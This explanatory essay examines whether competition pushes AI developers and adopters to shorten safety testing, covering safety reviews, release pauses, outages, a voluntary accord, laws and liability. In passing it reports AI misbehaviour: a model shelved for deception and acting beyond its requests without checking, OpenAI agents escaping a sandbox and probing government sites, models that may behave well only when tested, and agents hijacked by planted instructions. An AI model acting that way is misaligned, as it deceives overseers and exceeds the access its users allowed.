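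### What METR made of Anthropic's safety argument

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low in its August 2026 report, up from "very low" in the previous one. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument behind that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July.

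The reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples in the private version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

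They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut it, but removed nothing.

A safety argument based on what a model can't do has to be remade for each new model, and will eventually fail. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that this may happen soon. METR agreed with Anthropic in November that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

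### When a test stopped a release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them.

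OpenAI cancelled a finished model because of alignment tests, even though it was in the middle of its fastest run of releases and expected the model to be better at working unaided. This suggests that competitive pressure does not always override safety testing. OpenAI also says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases in general, though it gives no figure for the delay.

The decision was easier because GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks before, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell, and because it was able to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI therefore probably lost little from the lag. A company that had just lost its lead would have faced a harder choice.

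Customers would also have noticed the fault. A business that lets a model work on its files doesn't want one that deceives its staff or uses programs without permission. OpenAI would have borne much of the damage itself, like the insurer with a faulty claims model. It is less clear that a company would give up a release over a danger that falls mainly on strangers, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon.

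There is some evidence that companies also accept commercial costs to prevent harm to other people. Amodei's reply to Calvin lists safety measures that Anthropic took at commercial cost, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to the Mythos model. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, agrees that the listed measures cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations forced it to take several of them. OpenAI also added safeguards to GPT-6 Astra against hacking, whose victims would mostly be other people.

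### How to tell whether competition was the cause

People inside the companies blame competition. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that it pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton was in a position to know how Anthropic's safety team worked. But someone who sees a test cut short doesn't always know why, and a manager under any kind of pressure may blame a rival because that is the most acceptable excuse.

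Academic work hasn't settled the matter either. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and describes how ethical review can lose influence while it continues on paper. For example, shorter development cycles leave reviewers time to follow the procedure but not to examine much. The study relies on governance documents, public statements and reports, and does not try to establish causes. All four companies face strong competition, so the study cannot compare them with a company that has no rivals.

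A company that fears a rival will probably drop its slowest safety tests, even if they are cheap, and may spend more than ever on tests that finish overnight. Companies with other motives would probably make different cuts. A company that is short of money would probably drop its most expensive tests, including quick ones. A company whose managers believe that a model much like the last one needs less checking would probably drop tests for the dangers they consider remote.

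Shorter testing could also mean that testing has become more efficient, as OpenAI said in 2025. A company can check by running the older, slower tests after release and counting the serious faults that the faster tests missed. If there are hardly any, shortening the tests did little to weaken them.

Release dates offer further evidence. Qi's model predicts that they will cluster and that companies will stage launches strategically. Clusters alone prove little, because developers buy the same new chips at around the same time, so they may finish their models together. Stronger evidence would be a company's tests becoming shorter whenever a rival was about to launch, and only for the models that competed with the rival's. Hill and Stein's comparison of protein scientists used a similar approach.

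The best evidence of whether competition shortens safety testing would come from a sudden change in a rival's plans. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its competitors unexpectedly had more time. If one of them then extended the tests of a model it was about to release, competition had probably been keeping those tests short. Checking this would require the start and end dates of each version's testing, a list of the tests that the company planned but didn't run, and the name of whoever decided to drop them. Companies don't normally publish such records, but the assessors now working inside OpenAI could ask to see them.

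## Are businesses and public bodies really forced to adopt AI early?

The share of managers who say competitors pushed them to use AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) asked 942 businesses that used AI or were considering it for their main reasons. About 65% named efficiency or productivity, and 12% mentioned gaining an edge over competitors or keeping up with them. The business website Tech.co asked executives and managers where the pressure to use AI was coming from, and 58% of businesses using AI named competitors. Tech.co's question assumes there was pressure, so the 12% is probably the better guide to what managers think of first.

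That figure may still be too low. When the UK researchers interviewed businesses at length, many adopters said they had adopted AI mainly to stay competitive. They also believed that most businesses were using AI, although the survey put the share at 16%. One very small transport business said, "Everyone seems to be using it and everyone is talking about it." That sounds more like following a trend than responding to a rival that is taking its customers.

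Firms in the euro area tend to underestimate how many similar firms in their country have invested in AI. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, reports that 80% of firms guessed too low, and that the average guess was 18 percentage points below the true share. In an experiment designed by Baumann and colleagues, a randomly chosen half of the firms learned the true share. Those firms then planned to put almost 2 percentage points more of their investment into AI than the other half did. The average firm planned to put 9% of its investment into AI.

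This is the best evidence that rivals influence adoption, because the information went to randomly chosen firms. But it doesn't show that the firms acted out of fear. A firm might invest more because it expects to lose customers otherwise, or because it takes its competitors' choice as a sign that AI works, and only the first is forced adoption. The experiment also measured only firms' plans, and not whether they would test less.

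### The case that adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's abilities can improve much faster than organisations can make use of them. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and their work around it. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes could kill people. They also doubt that companies benefit from rushing. Uber and Cruise gave up developing driverless cars after serious accidents, while the more careful Waymo stayed in business.

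Surveys of how deeply firms use AI mostly support them. *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026) analysed answers from 314 Canadian firms, and the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, surveyed firms with at least ten employees.

| | Firms using AI at all | Firms using it heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Euro area, December 2025** (Ferrando and colleagues) | about 70% | 7% |
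| **Canada, December 2025** (Chawla and Arnburg) | 58% | 8% |
| **UK, June 2026** (ONS) | about 35% | 3–4% |

The first column varies so much partly because the surveys define AI differently and ask different kinds of firms. In all three surveys, fewer than one firm in ten uses AI heavily. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of US firms using AI had it in three or fewer parts of the business, most often sales and marketing. Most Canadian firms with no plans to adopt AI said it wasn't useful to them.

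Use is growing quickly, however. In Britain it has almost tripled from about 12% in September 2023. The American figures are harder to interpret. According to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The reported figure then jumped to about 18% because the Census Bureau had started asking about AI use in any part of the business.

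The wording then stayed the same for almost a year. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share hovered between 17% and 20% from December to early May. By early October it was 24.6%, so growth seems to have sped up over the summer. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it went from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October, as Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the Bureau's data. (Since 19 October the questionnaire has called AI "Super Intelligence", on the president's orders, which may make later answers hard to compare.)

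The claim that safety-critical users are cautious looks weaker. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that AI use in American health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in eleven months, slightly faster than in the economy as a whole. Those figures cover billing and letters as well as diagnosis, so they don't show that doctors trust AI with patients. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite a tool, made by the software company Epic, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when outside researchers reported in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of the cases at the hospital they studied.

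Scott Alexander, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that many professionals don't wait for their institutions to adopt AI. ONS surveys provide some evidence for this: 55% of British workers said they used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first includes people who use AI only to study. Still, a company can look slow to adopt AI while its staff rely on tools that nobody there has tested, as soldiers do in Kreps's account of "shadow" adoption.

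### How much they test

In the UK government survey, 71% of businesses that had adopted AI said they had considered it for about a year first. The researchers asked for an answer to the nearest year, and one year was the shortest answer they reported, so some of these businesses may have decided within weeks.

Small businesses often just tried AI out, while larger ones tended to calculate whether it would pay for itself. Neither method shows much about rare but serious mistakes. Two-thirds of businesses using AI said that people did significant work on its output or checked it carefully. Few of the businesses interviewed had a set procedure for checking, and most left it to whoever had used the tool.

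The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. About a third had no process. The share should have fallen if competition were causing organisations to drop tests, but a process can be very quick, and a secure tool can still give wrong answers. None of these surveys covered the most important question here, whether a firm had cut a test short because of a rival.

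Many firms also have little to lose by starting early. A small construction business told the UK researchers that with off-the-shelf software, "you can pick it up and drop it". More than a quarter of the businesses using AI had spent nothing on it in 2024. If a firm can stop at any time and somebody reads what the model writes, it gains little by waiting, and using AI before a formal test may be sensible. This reasoning doesn't apply if the model can pay invoices or delete files.

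### Have early adopters done better?

Most firms report little benefit from AI so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Ferrando and colleagues found no significant difference in productivity between users and non-users on average, although users in technology and research were more likely to report gains.

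Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues reached a more positive result in a study for the Bank for International Settlements, estimating that adopting AI makes a European firm's workers 4% more productive. Firms that use AI may have been better run to begin with, so the researchers replaced each firm's actual adoption with a prediction based on adoption rates among similar American firms. This solves the problem only if whatever led the American firms to adopt AI didn't raise European productivity in some other way.

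Interaksyon's *Early AI adopters saw drop in output before bouncing back* (2025) describes a study of American manufacturers between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, in which early adopters became less productive at first and later recovered. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large technology companies further along with AI tend to employ more people and have a higher market value relative to their assets. AI may have helped them grow, or successful companies may be better able to afford it.

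All of these studies measure what a firm gains by using AI, which is g in the insurance example. Nobody has measured d, the lag cost. If AI makes workers 4% more productive, a firm that waits six months misses six months of that gain whether or not it has any competitors. The firm is forced to adopt early only if waiting also loses it customers to competitors, and it would have to lose a lot of customers to justify skipping an important test.

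For most firms d is probably small. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI products have few network effects, meaning that a product doesn't become much more useful as more people use it, and that customers can easily switch. The paper is about competition between countries and developers, but the point applies to adopters too. A law firm that starts a year after its rival can buy the same model, or by then a better one. But it will have less practice using it, and some clients it lost to the rival may not return.

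Public bodies usually have even less to lose by waiting. A town council doesn't lose residents to the next town because it adopts a chatbot a year later. Ministers, tight budgets and long queues may still push it to hurry. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American agencies to adopt AI faster, though it also told them to test "high-impact" uses first. Whoever sets such a deadline can also move it, as with the Osprey. The situation is different for a public body with opponents, such as a tax office dealing with fraudsters, and for any organisation that has to protect a computer network from hackers.

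### Patches that cannot wait

The pressure is easiest to show in computer security. When researchers find a flaw in widely used software, its maker publishes a patch to fix it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong, then attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch. AI speeds up both the search for flaws and this comparison, so defenders have more patches to install and less time to test each one.

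Suppose that each day without a patch gives a hospital a 2% chance of an attack that would cost $10 million. Waiting costs $200,000 a day on average. If the patch itself has a 1% chance of breaking systems and causing $2 million of damage, installing it untested costs $20,000 on average. Even a perfect test would save no more than that $20,000, so it is worth running only if it takes less than about two and a half hours.

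A rushed update can also do serious damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers new instructions for recognising a method of attack. By Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the instructions made its program look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. A fault in an automated checker let the update through. CrowdStrike had not tried the update on an ordinary computer before sending it to every customer at once.

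The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many of the machines needed repair by hand. Some cautious customers had chosen to run an older version of the program, but that setting didn't cover this kind of update. CrowdStrike had a fast route for updates because it needed to keep up with attackers, but that need doesn't explain why it skipped a test that would have taken minutes. Competition doesn't explain the check that Knight Capital missed, either. CrowdStrike later began sending such updates out in stages.

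### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA all had outages within a week in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI didn't cause its outage.

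The NSA's outage has the clearest link to hurried patching. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and officials urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance. On the day of the outage, American authorities were already urging organisations to install another patch, for a flaw in the programming language Java that a start-up had found with AI.

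More time for testing wouldn't necessarily have prevented the other failures. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. The defect caused trouble only during a later upgrade, so a longer test of the fix alone might have missed it.

Security teams are under pressure to adopt AI as well as patches. FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports a survey in which the share of security professionals actively using AI in their strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, while failures also increased. AI tools can also give attackers something new to take over. The World Economic Forum warns that AI agents can end up with more access than they should have, and that attackers can manipulate them by exploiting design flaws or planting instructions in what the agents read.

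### Why adopters can fail together

CrowdStrike's customers had their computers crash at the same time because they all ran the same program. AI may create the same problem, since most businesses buy ready-made tools and many of those tools run on a few developers' models.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system that fails on one day in a hundred. If the systems fail independently, about ten hospitals have a failure on a typical day, and the other 990 can take some of their patients. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, none have a failure on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 have one on the remaining day. A hospital that tests its own system will measure a 1% failure rate in both cases, so somebody has to know what the other hospitals use to tell the two cases apart.

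Buying a second model as a backup helps less than it seems, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A backup from another company protects a hospital well if the first company's servers fail, but less well if both models misread the same kind of scan.

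Sharing a model can also make decisions worse even when the model doesn't fail. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan model two employers who choose from the same applicants. Each can rank them using its own judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second employer gets the next name on the same list, whereas if it used its own judgement it might notice a good applicant whom the algorithm had underrated. For some levels of accuracy, each employer does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. Testing the algorithm would not reveal this problem, only that the algorithm is more accurate.

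Adopters could limit the damage from a bad update by installing new versions on different days. If 100 of the 1,000 hospitals went first and the rest waited a week, a fault that appeared quickly would hit only those 100. A week's delay does almost no harm when the update is a new model for writing letters, but delaying a security patch would leave the other 900 hospitals open to attack all week.

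## What now slows the release of frontier AI, and does it bind competitors?

Adopters can delay installing a new model, but only its developer or a government can delay its release. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories said the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

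By December, a few constraints on releasing frontier AI were in place. Some bind a single company, and others cover everyone who sells in a given market. A company that obeys a constraint can fall behind only those rivals the constraint doesn't cover, so the number of competitors covered matters as much as how strict the constraint is.

### Anthropic slows down alone

In September, Anthropic's head argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the call, Demis Hassabis endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

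On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

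This is separate from Anthropic's pause in releases, though some headlines described it as one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

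Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, thinks it matters much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its research, so its staff can keep improving existing models and inventing methods for the delayed one.

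Both could be right. A customer may get the next model six weeks late even if the research behind later models has hardly slowed. But the less a delay slows research, the less time it gives safety work to catch up.

Lifland expects the 14-day wait to cause a longer delay. If Anthropic kept it up while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The effects add up because the wait applies to every new model. Suppose each new model lets researchers work twice as fast as the last. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken seven days with the new one, so each wait sets them back a week, and four waits set them back four weeks.

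Amodei wants a law that would at first make every company wait 60 to 90 days before release. Lifland estimates the effect at about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts that assume the wait begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors didn't punish the company for its caution, though the rise may have had other causes, since Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks and there were rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking. Nolan also reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, a setback that may outlast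 the delay.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is real restraint. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", so their evaluators may be able to check.

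### Can one company's caution spread?

Amodei calls his strategy of leading by example a "Race to the Top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

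The order of events offers some support for this. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI began its own pilot in November. But the idea had many supporters by then, so OpenAI might have done it anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them to fit in at Anthropic. He also thinks Anthropic's standard is far too low, in which case spreading it would not be enough.

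A practice that takes little time, such as giving evaluators access, should spread more easily than one that delays development by months. No rival had announced plans to copy Anthropic's pretraining delay, but only days had passed since Anthropic announced it.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did, and had less choice. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, attributes the slowdown to its models' break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it was preparing for release while it tightened and tested its research environments. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 19 August, when Hürriyet Daily News reported the pause in *OpenAI pauses major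 AI training run over cyber risks*.

Despite the repairs, OpenAI paused training again in late September after its agents escaped a sandbox the previous weekend (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

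OpenAI was under strong commercial pressure in August. The Chinese financial outlet Yicai (2026) reported that OpenAI had taken in $6.7 billion from April to June, against more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and that some investors were disappointed. OpenAI still paused training, so a company can do this even while it trails a rival in revenue. But OpenAI had just had a serious accident, and another could have hurt it more than losing two weeks of training. Altman also expected to release new models soon, and said the pause would affect later ones.

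The new safeguards include ongoing monitoring, which OpenAI estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, according to Yicai. A rival that doesn't monitor its models could use that computing power for research.

Yicai also quotes sceptics who fear that companies will use "paused for safety" as an excuse when training runs are going badly. Outsiders can't easily distinguish such a pause from one made for safety.

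### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the administration now calls AI. Five of the companies develop frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, designs AI chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that a company training and releasing frontier models should have:

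- Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in ways nobody intended.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

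At Boeing, a concern about faulty sensor data never went beyond colleagues. The fourth layer could help with that kind of failure because the auditors report to directors rather than to the managers whose product they check.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open turning its measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start". Two weeks earlier, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had criticised Amodei for comparing outside evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf argues that supervisors influence banks because serious government penalties back them.

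The main American developers all signed, so none of them falls behind the others by carrying out the audits. But a developer that did them half-heartedly would save time and staff without breaking any law.

Gan also points out that the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In his model, a lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before the accord, so the race continues at the same pace. The audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety work. Gan calculates that if all three labs devoted 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. A common rule on speed reduces the risk far more, even if labs still devote only 5% to safety.

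### Could companies simply agree to slow down?

If the same six companies took the obvious next step and agreed on how fast to release models, they might break US competition law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to release fewer models, or release them later, could look like a cartel restricting supply.

Good intentions may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to pause training. An American engineers' association once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, holding that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Nobody has tested in court how this ruling would apply to such a pause.

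Companies can more easily defend an agreement on how to test legally than one on when to release. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is probably lawful as long as they don't use the meetings to coordinate launches. A government could remove most of the legal risk by setting the pace of releases itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

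### What the laws require

Three laws deal directly with frontier models. None of them works like a drug licence, where the company has to wait for permission.

| | Status in December 2026 | What a large developer must do | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 (California)** | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | No |
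| **RAISE Act (New York)** | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reporting of incidents | No |
| **AI Act (European Union)** | Rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, and assess and reduce serious risks | Not in advance, but they can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases the model, so the law need not delay the release. It would have prevented the gap of about three weeks between the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the first account of its safety tests. But anyone who wants to adopt a model on the day it is released still has no time to read the report first.

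SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A company that promises in its framework not to release a model before certain safeguards are ready can be fined up to $1 million for breaking that promise. OpenAI took in about that much every 20 minutes this spring, though a public finding that it had broken a promise might hurt it more. The rule gives companies a reason to promise less, and they may weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the changes and their reasons.

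New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause could have delayed a release. The governor negotiated changes that removed it and brought the law close to California's.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three that could seriously delay a model's release. Developers must test their most powerful models and reduce the risks they find, and the European Commission can fine those that don't up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But each company decides for itself when it has done enough, and the Commission can overrule it only later. The same rules apply to everyone who sells in Europe, so a careful company doesn't lose European customers to a careless one. However, a developer can avoid the delay by releasing its model elsewhere first, as thalidomide's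 makers did when Kelsey held up their application.

### What stricter laws might do

Amodei proposes a federal law that would require outside testing of frontier models, and risk assessments whenever a company starts training one or using one internally. The government could block the release or even the training of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Unlike the laws now in force, this law could delay a release, and it would bind every American competitor.

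Lifland supports that power, though he expects disputes over how dangerous a model is because the science of risk assessment is immature. He thinks capping the computing power companies may use for AI research would be a better way to slow them down. Amodei is open to a cap but prefers blocking models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities. He argues that this gives companies a reason to make their technology safer, since those that do can proceed.

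His version depends on tests that can show which models are safe. If a model can recognise a test and behave well in it, the government may let an unsafe model through. A cap doesn't depend on such tests, but it slows a careful company as much as a reckless one. A cap is probably more reliable for the next few years, for the same reason that METR didn't think Anthropic's risk report could rule out misalignment.

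Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. In September they introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, 2026). The bill is not law, and Trump has resisted new safety rules. But Democrats won a majority in November's elections, and CyberScoop reports that their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has called AI regulation a top priority.

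Congress could also weaken the existing constraints on releases. Lotz describes a continuing dispute over whether a federal law should override state laws such as SB 53. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

### Liability and insurance

A company that can be sued for the damage its model does has a reason to test it even if no regulator is watching. Liability costs a careless company more than a careful one, unlike a voluntary delay. Amodei wants companies to stay liable whenever they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI law. He also thinks liability alone isn't enough, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

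Courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care. A developer could argue that it tested for as long as its competitors did, but that would be little reassurance if they had all cut their testing. American courts don't have to accept that argument. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, the owners of two tugs had not equipped them with working radios, so the crews missed a storm warning and the barges they were towing sank. Most tugs had no working radios either, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution.

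Insurers could make the risk of a lawsuit an immediate cost by charging less to companies that test their AI systems well. Many have tried to avoid the risk instead. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A few specialist insurers do sell AI cover.

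An insurance exclusion for AI could slow adopters down, since a hospital that has to pay for its own AI mistakes may want to test more. It doesn't reward careful developers. Insurers can estimate prices from past claims when accidents happen separately, but a fault in one widely used model could bring thousands of claims on the same day.

### Between states

No treaty limits the speed of AI development. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must stay in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from his office, says Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. As described so far, the compact would make governments and companies share more information but wouldn't limit how fast they develop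 AI.

China's government is also paying more attention to safety. Its planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay shows that officials can raise the subject openly, but not that China would accept a limit. For now, Washington and Beijing have a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

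A limit on capability research would be much harder to check than the Washington Treaty's limits on battleships. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and inspectors could count its chips, but neither would show what the chips are doing. In Gan's model, labs use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. A lab that raised the share of its chips used for capability research from 10% to 50% would look the same from outside.

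An inspector would have to see records of how a company uses its computers, and those records also contain the company's most valuable secrets. American companies have started to give embedded evaluators some of this access, but it is hard to imagine a Chinese or American lab giving it to the other country's government soon.

A shared measure of progress might help to pace frontier AI development. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI has published figures on how well its base models predict text and suggested that such figures could serve this purpose. They would show whether a company was speeding up if it reported them honestly for every model, including unreleased ones.

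### If we slow down, won't someone worse win?

The main objection to any measure that doesn't slow all competitors is that a developer who stops alone leaves a competitor to build the AI instead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives a numerical example. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then be a mistake.

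Slowing down is less drastic than stopping, but a company that slows down alone improves the overall chance of a good outcome only if the added safety outweighs its lower chance of finishing first. If companies A and B are equally likely to finish first, and the chance of a good outcome is 80% if A does and 60% if B does, the overall chance is 70%. If A then slows down, raising its figure to 85% but lowering its chance of finishing first to 40%, the overall chance is still 70% (0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 60). If both slow down and each raises its figure by 5 points, they remain equally likely to finish first and the overall chance rises to 75%.

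The example also assumes that the company is right to think it is safer than its competitor. If the competitor believes the same about itself, at least one of them is wrong, but each will refuse to slow down alone for fear of the other.

A law could remove this problem among American companies by binding them all, but it wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he wants to protect that lead by limiting chip exports. He writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they all slowed down by six weeks, they would lose between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

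Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. If the safety work takes only a few months, the United States can slow down without waiting for China, but if Lifland is right, it needs an agreement that nobody yet knows how to verify.
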